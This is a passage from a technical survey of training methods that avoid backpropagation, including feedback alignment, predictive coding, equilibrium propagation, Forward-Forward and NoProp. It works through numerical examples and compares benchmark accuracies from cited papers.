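The title's "backpropagation-free" is an overstatement, because in the ImageNet tests Lin and colleagues divided each network into three modules and used ordinary backpropagation inside each one. Using more modules lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 scored 85.4% with four modules and 81.5% with 16, compared with 92.2% for backpropagation. The main practical benefit is speed, because the modules can update in parallel. The estimated time for a backward pass through ResNet-32 fell from 3.45 to 0.78 milliseconds, counting only the slowest module.

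The method also loses a hardware advantage of fixed random feedback. Lin and colleagues cite optical devices that multiply by a fixed random matrix by scattering light. These devices would not work for feedback that must keep changing. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of training methods, concludes that the largest networks still depend on backpropagation or close relatives of it.

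### Accuracy and gradient angle can mislead

Researchers usually judge random feedback by the network's accuracy and the cosine similarity between its updates and the true gradient. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026) show in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* that a method can look successful by both measures even when its hidden layers have learned nothing useful. They trained a network with two residual blocks on CIFAR-10 and compared it with a copy whose blocks stayed at their random starting weights.

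| Training of the blocks | Accuracy | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 60.7% | about 1 |
| Feedback alignment | 34.5% | 0.48 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 29.7% | 0.19 |
| None | 34.9% | |

Training the blocks with feedback alignment was no better than leaving them random, and direct feedback alignment made them worse. The accuracy of 34.5% was still well above the 10% expected from guessing, and the cosine of 0.48 seems to show that the error signal was fairly good.

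An average cosine can hide large differences between layers. In a network with four blocks, feedback alignment had a cosine of 0.95 in the block nearest the output and 0.01 in the block nearest the input. With direct feedback alignment, the cosine was about zero in the block nearest the output and 0.39 in the block nearest the input.

The true gradient can also become too small for a cosine comparison. Under direct feedback alignment, the hidden values grew from about 100 to about 100 million. The network's final normalisation step divides by their size, so the true gradient shrank to around 10⁻⁹. PyTorch's cosine function treats any length below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸, so the reported number no longer measured an angle.

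Hao and colleagues used the same training settings for all the methods, and feedback alignment might have beaten the frozen network if its settings had been chosen separately. Still, any method should pass their comparison with untrained blocks. Lillicrap and colleagues ran a similar check in 2016 by freezing the first layer of a small network, and found that feedback alignment made useful changes to that layer.

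### Random feedback through step units

As written, none of these methods can train a hidden step unit, because all three formulas include the slope f′(aⱼ), which for a step unit is zero on either side of the threshold. Product feedback alignment and the nonlinear version also include this slope.

Direct feedback alignment sends the error signal to each layer without passing it through the others, so layers of smooth units can learn even below a step layer. The step layer itself still cannot learn. If the step units are given substitute derivatives, each layer's error signal includes only one substitute derivative, rather than one for every step layer above it.

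The simplest way to train the step unit is to drop the slope from the formula, which combines random feedback with the identity version of the straight-through estimator. In the earlier network with one hidden step unit, w₁ = 0.2, w₂ = 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and the desired output is 1. A feedback weight of 0.7 gives a derivative of −0.7 for w₁. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update raises w₁ by 0.07, and the unit turns on after the fifth.

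With a feedback weight of −0.7, however, w₁ falls and the unit stays off. Its output is 0, so w₂ does not change and cannot take the sign of the feedback weight. A sign unit avoids this problem because it outputs −1 when it is off, so w₂ falls below zero, matches the sign of the feedback weight and removes the error. A unit with outputs 0 and 1 can also recover if other examples turn it on.

Alignment can also begin with many examples. Suppose a sign unit's input weights start at zero, and let A be the sum of −e · x over a batch, where x is the list of inputs. The first update, which leaves out the slope, makes the input weights a positive multiple of bA, so the unit then outputs sign(b) · sign(A · x). Over the batch, −e tends to be positive when A · x is positive, so the update to w₂ usually has the sign of b, as in the linear network. This explains how alignment can start in one layer,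 but it does not guarantee that a deep step network will learn.

In the best-known experiment with spikes, Lillicrap and colleagues used random feedback to train three hidden layers of 1,500 binary units on MNIST and reached a test error of 1.8%. Each unit added up its input over time and fired with a probability given by an S-shaped curve. The weight updates used the slope of the logistic curve, but they found that rough approximations of such slopes worked nearly as well. This is good evidence that random feedback can train units with binary outputs, although these units had no fixed threshold.

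The feedback in that experiment was a graded signal rather than spikes. It represented a firing rate above or below a resting level, so it could carry both positive and negative errors. Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 version of direct feedback alignment that works with whole spike trains and is meant for training on a chip. *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (2019) gives a rule that makes the feedback weights more like the forward ones, which improved training compared with fixed random feedback.

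Nøkland suggested measuring how a unit responds to feedback instead of computing its derivative. The feedback is added to the unit's total input, and the resulting change in output can drive the weight update. For a step unit, the feedback has to be large enough to push the input across the threshold. If the input is 0.3 below the threshold, a feedback signal of 0.2 has no effect on the output, while one of 0.4 turns the unit on. Nøkland did not test this proposal.

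### Recovering weights and slopes from noise

Ikemoto uses noise to estimate both quantities that a step network lacks: the backward weights and a nonzero slope. Each unit compares its total with two independent noise values and fires if the total lies between them. If F(a) is the probability that a noise value is below a, the unit fires with probability

2F(a) · (1 − F(a))

This is a smooth curve that peaks at 0.5. The network estimates its slope without a formula for the noise. It shifts the total up and down by a small amount h, using the same noise values both times, and divides the difference in firing rates by 2h.

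The same random firing lets the network estimate its forward weights. Suppose a unit fires half the time, so its output has a variance of 0.25, and it connects to the next unit through a weight of 0.8. If the other units vary independently, the covariance between the first unit's output and the next unit's total input is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Dividing this by the variance gives the weight, 0.8. The network can then send errors backwards through these estimated weights.

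On a subset of MNIST, networks with up to four hidden layers came within two percentage points of backpropagation's accuracy. The method uses an estimate of the forward weights as feedback, so it should avoid the alignment problems of fixed random feedback. But the estimate requires many noisy samples. For a unit with 100 independent inputs of similar strength, the typical error after 100 samples is about as large as the weight, and reducing it to a tenth of the weight takes about 10,000 samples.

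## Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation on ImageNet

Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation obtain an error signal for every layer by letting the network's activity settle into a stable state of an energy function. Each weight then changes according to quantities in the two layers it connects. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) combined the two methods to train a ten-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet. The correct class was missing from the network's top five predictions for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained with backpropagation. Because of the settling, training took 18 days, compared with 36 hours for backpropagation. The hidden units were ReLUs. With step units, the energy can have its minimum in the right place, but settling by gradient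 descent cannot find it.

### Settling the activities, then changing the weights

Predictive coding began as a theory of how the brain processes sensory signals. As a training method, it lets the hidden activities depart from the values that a forward pass would give them. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors. For a linear network with one hidden unit, the energy is:

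E = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(d − w₂h)²

During training, the input stays fixed at x and the output at the desired value d. In the first phase, the weights stay constant and h changes to lower the energy. In the second phase, h stays constant and each weight takes one gradient step on the same energy.

Take x = 1, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and d = 3. A forward pass gives h = 1 and an output of 2, so the ordinary loss is 0.5. The derivative that drives the settling is:

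∂E/∂h = (h − w₁x) − w₂(d − w₂h)

The first term pulls h towards the prediction from below, and the second pulls it towards a value that would give the right output. With a step size of 0.1, h goes from 1 to 1.2, then 1.3, then 1.35, and settles at 1.4. The hidden error is then 0.4, the output error is 0.2, and the energy is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. This energy equals the ordinary loss divided by 1 + w₂² = 5.

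The weight changes are:

Δw₁ = ε(h − w₁x) · x

Δw₂ = ε(d − w₂h) · h

| Method | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2ε | ε |
| Predictive coding | 0.4ε | 0.28ε |

Both methods increase both weights, but in different proportions. Dividing backpropagation's changes by 5 gives 0.4 for w₁ and 0.2 for w₂. The extra 0.08 for w₂ comes from the divisor in the settled energy, 1 + w₂², because increasing w₂ makes the divisor larger and so lowers the energy.

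Each update is local because it multiplies one layer's error by the activity of the layer below. Once the activities settle, all layers can update in parallel. The output error reaches h through w₂, the same weight that carried the signal forward, so standard predictive coding still requires weight transport.

### Free and nudged phases

Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published equilibrium propagation in 2017. It applies to any system that settles into a stationary state of an energy function, including some physical devices. In the free phase, only the input is fixed, and the settled output is the system's answer. In the nudged phase, a weak force pulls the output towards the desired value. The total energy becomes

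F = E + βC

where C is the loss at the output and β is a small number that sets the strength of the nudge.

The difference between the two settled states gives the gradient of the loss. Let G be the total energy once the system has settled. A small change in β or in a weight w also shifts the settled state, but this shift has no first-order effect on G, because the energy is flat in every direction at a stationary state. Only the direct effects remain:

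∂G/∂β = C

∂G/∂w = ∂E/∂w

Differentiating the first equation by w and the second by β must give the same result, because the order of differentiation does not matter. Therefore:

dC/dw = d/dβ (∂E/∂w)

At β = 0, the left-hand side is the gradient of the ordinary loss. The right-hand side is a rate of change, which two measurements can approximate:

dC/dw ≈ (1/β) · [∂E/∂w in the nudged state − ∂E/∂w in the free state]

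In a predictive coding network, the free state is the result of a forward pass. All the prediction errors are zero there, so the second measurement is zero and the estimate depends only on the nudged state. In the example, the estimate for w₁ is −2/(1 + 5β), and the true gradient is −2. A nudge of β = 0.01 gives −1.905. Nudging the output away from the target, with β = −0.01, gives −2.105.

Centred nudging uses both signs of β and averages the two estimates. Here the average is −2.005, which cuts the error from about 5% to 0.25%. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to β for a one-sided estimate and β² for a centred one, but centred nudging requires the network to settle twice per example. With random nudging, the network settles once per example and the sign of β is chosen at random, so the errors tend to cancel over many examples.

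Standard predictive coding is the opposite extreme. As β grows without limit, the output approaches d and the prediction errors in the example approach 0.4 and 0.2, as found above. The choice between a weak nudge and a fixed output matters on harder tasks. Kerjan's group compared nudging with moving the output part of the way to the target and holding it there. All versions did about equally well on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, nudging with cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification, was clearly better unless every nudge was towards the target.

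### Error signals that fade with depth

Simulations of predictive coding usually start from a forward pass, so at first only the output has an error. If the step size for settling is λ, the top hidden layer moves by about λ times the error signal. The next layer down responds to this smaller change, so it moves by about λ² times the signal. *ePC* (Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues, 2025) showed that, apart from the effects of the weights, the first signal to reach a layer k steps below the output is λᵏ times its original size.

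Typical step sizes are between 0.01 and 0.1, so the signal shrinks to a hundred-millionth within four to eight layers. A 32-bit floating-point number near 1 cannot register a change that small. In a 20-layer linear network, the signal took nearly 100 settling steps to reach the bottom, and deep nonlinear networks needed more than 100,000 steps to settle properly. If settling stops too soon, the lower layers stay at their random starting weights. A layer that has barely begun to move can also look settled.

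Accuracy drops substantially on CIFAR-10. The VGG networks in this table are plain convolutional networks, and the number in each name is the number of layers.

| Network | Predictive coding | Error-based version | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 86.7% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| VGG-7 | 77.8% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| VGG-9 | 76.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 53.7% | 92.2% | 92.4% |

The 53.7% comes from an earlier benchmark, because ResNet-18 was unstable in the new experiments.

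Goemaere and colleagues' own remedy, the error-based version, adjusts the prediction errors directly instead of the activities. It reaches the same settled state, and in one test did so over 100 times faster. But it finds each adjustment by applying the chain rule backwards from the output through the whole network, so it runs backpropagation's backward pass at every settling step. This makes it useful for studying predictive coding but not for avoiding backpropagation. In these experiments, the method also consistently worked best with settings under which it approximated backpropagation.

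### 128 layers on simple tasks

Deep predictive coding networks also have a problem that arises before any error signal exists. With standard starting weights, the activities in the forward pass shrink towards zero or grow out of control, much as they do in other deep networks. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) fixes this with a scaling rule from backpropagation research. It uses networks with shortcut connections and divides each hidden layer's contribution to the running total by √(NL), where N is the width and L the number of layers. This keeps the total about the same size at any depth.

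With this scaling, they trained networks of up to 128 layers. Accuracy reached about 98% on MNIST after five passes through the data and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST in fewer than 15. Learning rates chosen on an 8-layer network also worked at 128 layers, which avoided a compute-intensive search. The result is good evidence that predictive coding can be stable at great depth. It does not show that the network made use of its depth, because networks with two hidden layers already exceed 98% on MNIST.

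Each update used as many settling steps as there were hidden layers. Using a single step lowered accuracy, especially in deeper networks. The scaling did not make settling easier. In the one-unit example, the energy has a curvature of 5, and each step of 0.1 halves the distance to the settled value. With many activities, the curvature differs by direction. The steepest direction limits the step size, so the activities settle very slowly along the flattest direction. Innocenti and colleagues found that the ratio between these two curvatures grows with depth and during training.

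Depth also limited equilibrium propagation in Hopfield networks, where signals pass both ways through the same weights. Such a network has no forward pass, so it has to settle even to produce an output. E P and Srinivasan (2025), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, found that using more than five convolutional layers in a row slowed training without improving accuracy much. Adding shortcut connections let them train a network with 13 sets of weights. It scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 71.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 93.8% and 75.1% for a similar feedforward network trained with backpropagation.

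Each update in the 13-layer network took 120 settling steps in the free phase and 50 for each of two nudges. Training for 300 passes took more than 30 hours on one graphics processor. It also used slightly more memory than backpropagation (1,612 megabytes against 1,324), even though the method needs no stored backward pass.

### Ten layers on full-size ImageNet

Kerjan and colleagues kept the signal from fading by changing how the network settles. They set the step size λ to 1, so λᵏ is also 1 and the signal does not shrink. Steps this large worked poorly when all the layers moved at once, so the team updated the even-numbered layers first and then the odd-numbered ones, holding each layer's neighbours still while it moved. One round of these updates carries the signal down two layers. The ImageNet network used ten rounds, about twice the number needed for the signal to reach the first layer.

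| Training method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Time on one A100 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium propagation, centred | 33.81% | 13.23% | 18 days |
| Equilibrium propagation, random | 34.73% | 14.02% | 10 days |
| Backpropagation | 32.35% | 12.20% | 36 hours |

The centred version's top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong, is about 1.5 percentage points higher than backpropagation's. In the tests of fixed random feedback on ImageNet, the gap was about 30 to 50 points. Adding shortcuts to the network made hardly any difference. According to Kerjan's group, nobody had previously trained a network on full-size ImageNet with either predictive coding or equilibrium propagation.

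The one-unit linear example shows why the match is so close. If the output value is free and is nudged with β = 0.01, it moves from 2 to 2.01 in the first round. The hidden activity then moves from 1 to 1 + 2 × 0.01 = 1.02, while its fully settled value is 1.019. Dividing the hidden error of 0.02 by β gives 2, which is exactly backpropagation's change in w₁ before the learning rate. In a linear network, the first errors to reach each layer are backpropagation's error signal multiplied by β. Equilibrium propagation with a weak nudge therefore computes almost the same gradient as backpropagation, but its extra rounds and second nudge are a large part of why training took 12 times as long.

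On ImageNet, the nudged states often did not have the lowest energy. The total energy was often higher after settling than before, so the network may have stopped at a local minimum or a saddle point. This does not invalidate the method, because the derivation only requires the energy to be flat at the settled state.

A physical device that settled by itself might remove most of the computation. Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether predictive coding networks could run efficiently on such hardware, and they did not design theirs for it. They chose these networks to help determine whether simulations of physical devices have been hard to scale because of the learning method or because of the devices themselves. The ImageNet result suggests that the devices are the larger problem.

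*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) reports that predictive coding networks still usually perform worse beyond about seven layers. The paper's method joins the first and last hidden layers of a shallow network into a loop, so an error never has to cross more than four layers. The signal can go round the loop many times while the network settles, which gives the effect of depth. The circular networks matched much larger predictive coding networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One version solved 99.3% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, and harder puzzles took more settling steps. A circular Transformer trained to predict text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, performed as well as a deep equilibrium model of the same size. A deep equilibrium model applies one block repeatedly until its output stops changing.

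### Wide networks compute backpropagation's gradient

Equilibrium propagation approaches backpropagation when the nudge is weak. Standard predictive coding, which holds the output at its target, approaches backpropagation when the network is much wider than it is deep. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) proved the predictive coding result for linear networks.

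The proof starts from the settled energy. In the one-unit example it was the loss divided by 1 + w₂². For a deeper linear network with one output, it is:

settled energy = loss / (1 + Σ ‖Pₗ‖²)

Pₗ is the product of all the weight matrices between hidden layer l and the output, and the sum runs over the hidden layers. If the sum is close to zero, the settled energy nearly equals the loss, and both methods compute nearly the same gradient.

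The sum depends on how the designer scales the weights. Innocenti and colleagues require that activities and outputs neither vanish nor explode as the network grows, and that the hidden layers keep learning. Among the scalings they considered, the same ones meet these conditions for predictive coding and backpropagation. With these scalings, each hidden layer adds about 1/N to the sum, so L layers add about L/N. The relative difference between the two gradients is also of order L/N. Ignoring constants, it is about 3% for 32 layers of 1,024 units and 25% for 128 layers of 512.

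When many hidden units together correct the output, each activity needs to change only slightly from its forward-pass value, and most of the error remains at the output. In the one-unit example, a single activity had to make most of the correction. Width alone is not enough, because with the usual starting weights the squared output weights add up to about 1 at any width, so the divisor does not approach 1. Wide networks scaled this way are also unstable, because their outputs grow with width during training.

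Experiments on nonlinear networks agreed with the theorem. The two gradients pointed in almost the same direction in wide residual networks, in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and in small transformers trained on Shakespeare, provided that the activities had time to settle. The deepest networks needed up to 100,000 settling steps per weight update. The runs lasted only 100 updates, so they don't show what final accuracy the networks would reach. In the μPC experiments, the gradients were similarly close at the start of training but diverged later, though those networks did not use the learning rate that the scaling rule prescribes.

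### Whether settling first improves learning

If predictive coding takes more computation than backpropagation to get the same gradient, it is only worth using on special hardware. Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that it can learn better than backpropagation, because it settles the activities before changing the weights, and the resulting changes interfere less with what the network has already learned. Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz tested this claim mathematically in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026).

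Their example is a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs. All the weights are 1 and the input is 1, so both outputs are 1. The desired outputs are −1 and 1, so only the first needs to change. For a small learning rate ε, one update changes the outputs as follows.

| Method | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | −4ε | −2ε |
| Predictive coding | −1.11ε | −0.44ε |

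Both methods lower the shared hidden weight, which disturbs the second output. For each unit of useful change in the first output, backpropagation moves the second by 0.5 and predictive coding by 0.4. Predictive coding interferes less because the hidden activity settles at 1/3, leaving a positive error at the second output. This error raises that output's own weight, which partly offsets the change. If the output weights learn three times as fast as the hidden weight, the second output does not move. Oliviers and colleagues proved that suitable learning rates for each layer always achieve this in a linear network trained on one example at a time.

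In one set of experiments, predictive coding learned from fewer examples than backpropagation, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method. Most of the networks were linear, with 20 units per layer, and the others were small nonlinear networks trained to reproduce images. In theory, the advantage is greatest in deep, narrow networks and in pretrained networks whose weights amplify some directions far more than others.

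The two 2026 results are compatible. Predictive coding differs most from backpropagation when a network is narrow for its depth, and the difference disappears when the network is wide. Large language models are typically at least ten times wider than they are deep, so under stable scaling they should benefit little from predictive coding.

Innocenti and colleagues examined another claimed advantage of predictive coding, faster escape from regions where the loss is almost flat. In a chain of three weights, all equal to 0.01, with an input and a desired output of 1, backpropagation's derivative for each weight contains the product of the other two, so its size is only 0.0001. Increasing the last weight also lowers the settled energy by increasing the energy's divisor, which gives that weight a derivative of about 0.01. Predictive coding therefore starts learning much sooner. But the large speed-ups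 occur in networks that are deeper than they are wide and begin with small weights, and such networks become unstable as depth or width grows.

Settling first helps small networks, but there is no good evidence that it helps large ones. Innocenti's doctoral thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), reports that the claimed advantages "have not been consistently observed".

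### Step units in an energy function

The energy of a predictive coding network has two common forms, and gradient-based settling fails with step units in both. Take the earlier step network, with x = 1, w₁ = 0.2, w₂ = 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 and a desired output of 1. The first form compares the hidden activity with the unit's output:

E = ½(h − H(w₁x − 0.5))² + ½(d − w₂h)²

The unit is off, but the output error pulls h up to 0.49, which gives the hidden unit an error. The derivative for w₁ multiplies that error by the slope of the step, which is zero, so w₁ does not change. The settling rule for the layer below contains the same slope, so the error does not reach that layer either. The output weight w₂ rises, but in response to an activity of 0.49, which a step unit cannot produce. When the network next runs forward on this input, the unit is still off and the output is still 0.

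A substitute derivative would allow training to change w₁. If the substitute slope is 1, w₁ rises by 0.49ε, compared with 0.8ε for the straight-through estimator. As before, the substitute also raises w₁ when the desired output is 0.3 and the unit should stay off.

The second form makes the hidden variable z the unit's total input before the threshold:

E = ½(z − w₁x)² + ½(d − w₂H(z − 0.5))²

The slope of the step no longer appears in the derivative for w₁, but it does appear in the rule for settling z. At z = 0.2 the second term is flat, so z does not move, the hidden error stays at zero and w₁ does not change.

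Comparing the energies of whole states gives a different answer. With the unit off, the energy is 0.5. Moving z just past the threshold adds ½ × 0.3² = 0.045 but cuts the output term to 0.02, for a total of 0.065. The lowest-energy state therefore has the unit on, and in that state the local rule raises w₁ by 0.3ε. If the desired output is 0.3, the energy is 0.045 with the unit off and 0.17 with it on, so the unit correctly stays off. This energy gives the right signal in both cases, including the one where the straight-through estimator fails.

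A settling procedure that can jump across thresholds could use this signal. Bergmeister and colleagues use projections to make a similar choice for one unit at a time. But finding the lowest-energy state of a whole network means searching through combinations of on and off units, and the number of combinations doubles with every unit added.

Equilibrium propagation also needs a stronger nudge. Its derivation assumes that the settled state changes smoothly with β, but a step unit either stays as it is or flips. In the example with a desired output of 1, turning the unit on lowers the total energy only when β is above about 0.10. With β = 0.01, even a perfect search would leave the unit off in both phases, so the estimated gradient for w₁ would be zero.

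An Ising machine is a physical device whose many two-valued elements tend to settle into a joint state of low energy. Kerjan and colleagues cite work by Laydevant, Marković and Grollier, who used equilibrium propagation in 2024 to train an Ising machine built by D-Wave, though only on a very small scale.

*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes Axon, a simulator in which spiking networks first settle on a prediction and then receive the actual outcome. The spiking units represent the difference between these two phases as a change in firing rate. A connection strengthens if activity rises from the first phase to the second and weakens if it falls. Axon therefore doesn't need the separate error units that predictive coding usually assumes, for which O'Reilly finds little evidence in the brain.

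Experiments on pairs of neurons fit this rule. Connections strengthened when the firing rate rose from 25 to 50 spikes per second halfway through a 200-millisecond period, weakened when it fell from 50 to 25, and did not change when it was steady. Over half that period, 25 spikes per second produces about two or three spikes, and 50 produces about five. The learning signal is therefore a graded difference between spike counts, which a single step unit with one output per example cannot provide. O'Reilly reports that Axon networks have learned a wide range of tasks based on human cognition, a different kind of test from ImageNet accuracy.

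## Forward-Forward and other networks trained one layer at a time

Forward-Forward and similar methods give each layer a complete objective of its own, so no error passes from one layer to another. In predictive coding, every layer also has an error signal, but that signal starts at the output and must pass down through the layers. The original Forward-Forward algorithm is far less accurate than backpropagation on photographs. Training each layer to predict the label works much better. These methods can still train a network with a step function between layers, but a step inside a layer's own objective still has a slope of zero.

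### Goodness and the update for one layer

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm in 2022. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, his motivation was that backpropagation is implausible as a model of the brain. The algorithm replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses positive data, such as images with their correct labels, and the other uses negative data, such as the same images with wrong labels. Each layer learns to respond strongly to positive data and weakly to negative data.

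The strength of the response is called goodness. For a layer with outputs hⱼ it is

G = Σⱼ hⱼ²

The layer estimates the probability that its input is positive as p = 1/(1 + e^(θ−G)), where θ is a threshold. Its loss for one positive and one negative input is

E = −ln p⁺ − ln(1 − p⁻)

and gradient descent changes the weight from input i to ReLU unit j by

Δwⱼᵢ = 2ε · [(1 − p⁺) · hⱼ⁺ · xᵢ⁺ − p⁻ · hⱼ⁻ · xᵢ⁻]

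The rule is local, because p depends only on the layer's own total goodness.

Take a layer with two ReLU units and three inputs. The first input is an image of a single pixel, which is on, and the other two stand for the labels A and B. The correct label is A, so the positive input is (1, 1, 0) and the negative input is (1, 0, 1). The units' weights are (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.3, 0), and θ is 1. At first, p⁺ is 0.5 and p⁻ is 0.56. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first unit's weight from label B changes by −2 × 0.1 × 0.56 × 1 × 1 = −0.11. Updating all six weights in this way gives:

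| | Outputs, label A | Goodness, label A | Outputs, label B | Goodness, label B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60, 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.52 |
| After | 0.61, 0.90 | 1.19 | 0.84, 0.47 | 0.92 | 1.26 |

To make a prediction, the trained network likewise runs the image once with each possible label, adds up the goodness of all the layers, and chooses the label with the highest total. After the update, this layer would choose A. Choosing among K classes this way takes K times as much computation as a single forward pass (Wu, Liu and Chen, *The Price of Locality*, 2026).

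### Why each layer normalises its outputs

After the update, the outputs for the positive input have a squared length of 1.19, and those for the negative input 0.92. A second layer that merely copied its inputs would separate the two just as well and would have nothing to learn. Each layer therefore rescales its outputs before passing them on. Yao, Chen and Kuo (2026), in *HCL-FF*, give the formula, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, as

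zⱼ = hⱼ / √(G/N)

where N is the number of units. In the example, the two patterns become (0.79, 1.17) and (1.23, 0.69). Both have a squared length of 2, so only the direction of the pattern reaches the next layer.

Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026) proved in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* that rescaling every pattern to length 1 instead of √N makes the goodness of later layers collapse as the layers get wider.

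They also derived conditions under which the sum of squares is the right thing to measure. Suppose that the units' totals are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and that their variance is larger for positive data. The sum of their squares then contains all the information in the totals about whether the data was positive or negative. For 100 units with a variance of 1.2 on positive data and 1 on negative data, the best threshold for the sum is 109, between its averages of 120 and 100. ReLU weakens the test somewhat because it removes the negative totals. Trained networks met these conditions poorly. The spread of the totals was at most 1.2 times as large for positive data, and the activity was concentrated in a few directions.

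Some versions of the algorithm use only the difference G⁺ − G⁻, so a layer can lower its loss just by scaling up its weights. In the example, doubling all the weights multiplies the difference of 0.27 by four, but the layer is no better at telling the two inputs apart. Giannitrapani and Frezza prevented this by measuring activity relative to its usual spread on negative data. This raised the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the network's features by four to seven points in eight of nine combinations of dataset and depth, and closed 16% to 61% of the gap to backpropagation. Hinton's fixed threshold also keeps the weights from growing out of control, but on its own it brought no such gain.

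Normalisation discards useful information, because goodness trains only the length of the pattern and normalisation removes that length. Yao and colleagues measured the effect in an earlier variant called DeeperForward. A linear classifier trained on the last layer's outputs reached 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 before normalisation and 76.9% after it.

### A classifier on every layer

A more direct way to train one layer at a time is to attach a small classifier to each layer. The layer and its classifier learn together to predict the correct label, and no gradient passes to the layer below. This method needs no negative data and gives each layer information about all the classes instead of a yes-or-no comparison. It still uses the chain rule to compute the gradient for the layer's weights through the classifier and the layer's activation function, whereas Forward-Forward differentiates only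 the goodness and the activation function.

Wu and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using convolutional networks of three depths.

| Method | 3 layers | 6 layers | 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward | 48.0% | 52.3% | 54.1% |
| Classifier on each layer | 82.5% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Small network on each layer | 80.7% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Backpropagation | 79.3% | 85.3% | 86.1% |

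Nøkland and Eidnes introduced the classifier method in 2019. It beats backpropagation at three layers but doesn't improve with more. AugLocal, in the third row, keeps improving with depth, but it is hardly local. In the six-layer network, its first layer learns through a helper network of five more layers, so the gradient passes through about as many layers as in ordinary backpropagation.

The Forward-Forward scores depend heavily on the setup. In another test in the same paper, a three-layer network with the same numbers of channels reached 73.7%, 2.3 points below backpropagation. On much deeper residual networks, the original algorithm scored between 31% and 35%, while the classifier method reached 89% to 90% and backpropagation about 95%.

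Both methods fall further behind backpropagation on harder tasks. Wu's group trained language models on web text and measured perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely next words. With seven million weights, the perplexity was 138 for backpropagation, 166 for a classifier on each layer and 516 for Forward-Forward. With 124 million weights, the figures were 28, 42 and 258, so backpropagation improved most proportionally.

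### NoProp: every block cleans up a noisy label

Li, Teh and Pascanu (2025), in *NoProp*, removed the dependence between layers during training altogether. Their network consists of ten blocks, and each block receives the original image and a noisy version of the label. The label is a list of numbers u, in the simplest case a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training adds random noise n to it:

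z = √s · u + √(1 − s) · n

The share s is close to 0 for the first block and rises towards 1 for the last. Each block learns to recover u from z and the image by reducing the squared distance between its estimate and u.

Suppose the correct class is the third of three, s is 0.5 and the noise is (0.5, −0.2, −0.9). The noisy label z is then (0.35, −0.14, 0.07). Its largest entry is for the first class, so the block has to use the image to correct it. Because z comes from the true label and not from the block below, the blocks can train separately and in any order. To classify a new image, the network starts with pure noise as z, and each block in turn moves z towards its own guess of the label.

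Each block contains several convolutional and fully connected layers, which learn by ordinary backpropagation within the block. The name NoProp therefore means only that there is no backpropagation between blocks.

The table shows test accuracy for two ways of representing the label. In the prototype version, u is a learned image for each class.

| Dataset | NoProp, simple label | Backpropagation, simple label | NoProp, prototype | Backpropagation, prototype |
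|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 79.9% | 80.5% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.9% | 45.9% | 46.1% | 47.8% |

With simple labels, NoProp also used less memory than backpropagation, for example 0.64 gigabytes instead of 1.17 on CIFAR-10. But both methods were tested only on the same unusual architecture, without data augmentation. Backpropagation reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a standard residual network. And because every block sees the image directly, a good result does not show that the blocks build on one another as layers normally do. Li and colleagues make the similar point that the designer fixes in advance what each block's output should represent, so the network does not learn its own sequence of intermediate representations.

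Versions that replaced the ten blocks with one block applied 1,000 times did worse. With simple labels, one reached 33.7% on CIFAR-100 and another 6.4%.

### Moving inputs and similar representations

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for why Forward-Forward performs worse than backpropagation. One is that all the layers usually train at the same time, so every update to one layer changes the inputs of the next, which has to keep adjusting.

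They proved part of this for wide residual networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. If only one layer trains, its loss approaches the best value in that region exponentially fast. If all the layers train together, they proved only that the average loss comes within some distance of the best value. Their upper bound on this distance grows with how strongly the layers amplify changes, but an upper bound does not prove that the network must stop short. The evidence for that is an experiment with networks of 2 to 16 layers on artificial data, in which the loss fell quickly for about 1,000 updates and then slowed at a level that depended on depth. It would be easy to keep each layer's inputs from changing during its training by training the layers in order and freezing each one before starting the next.

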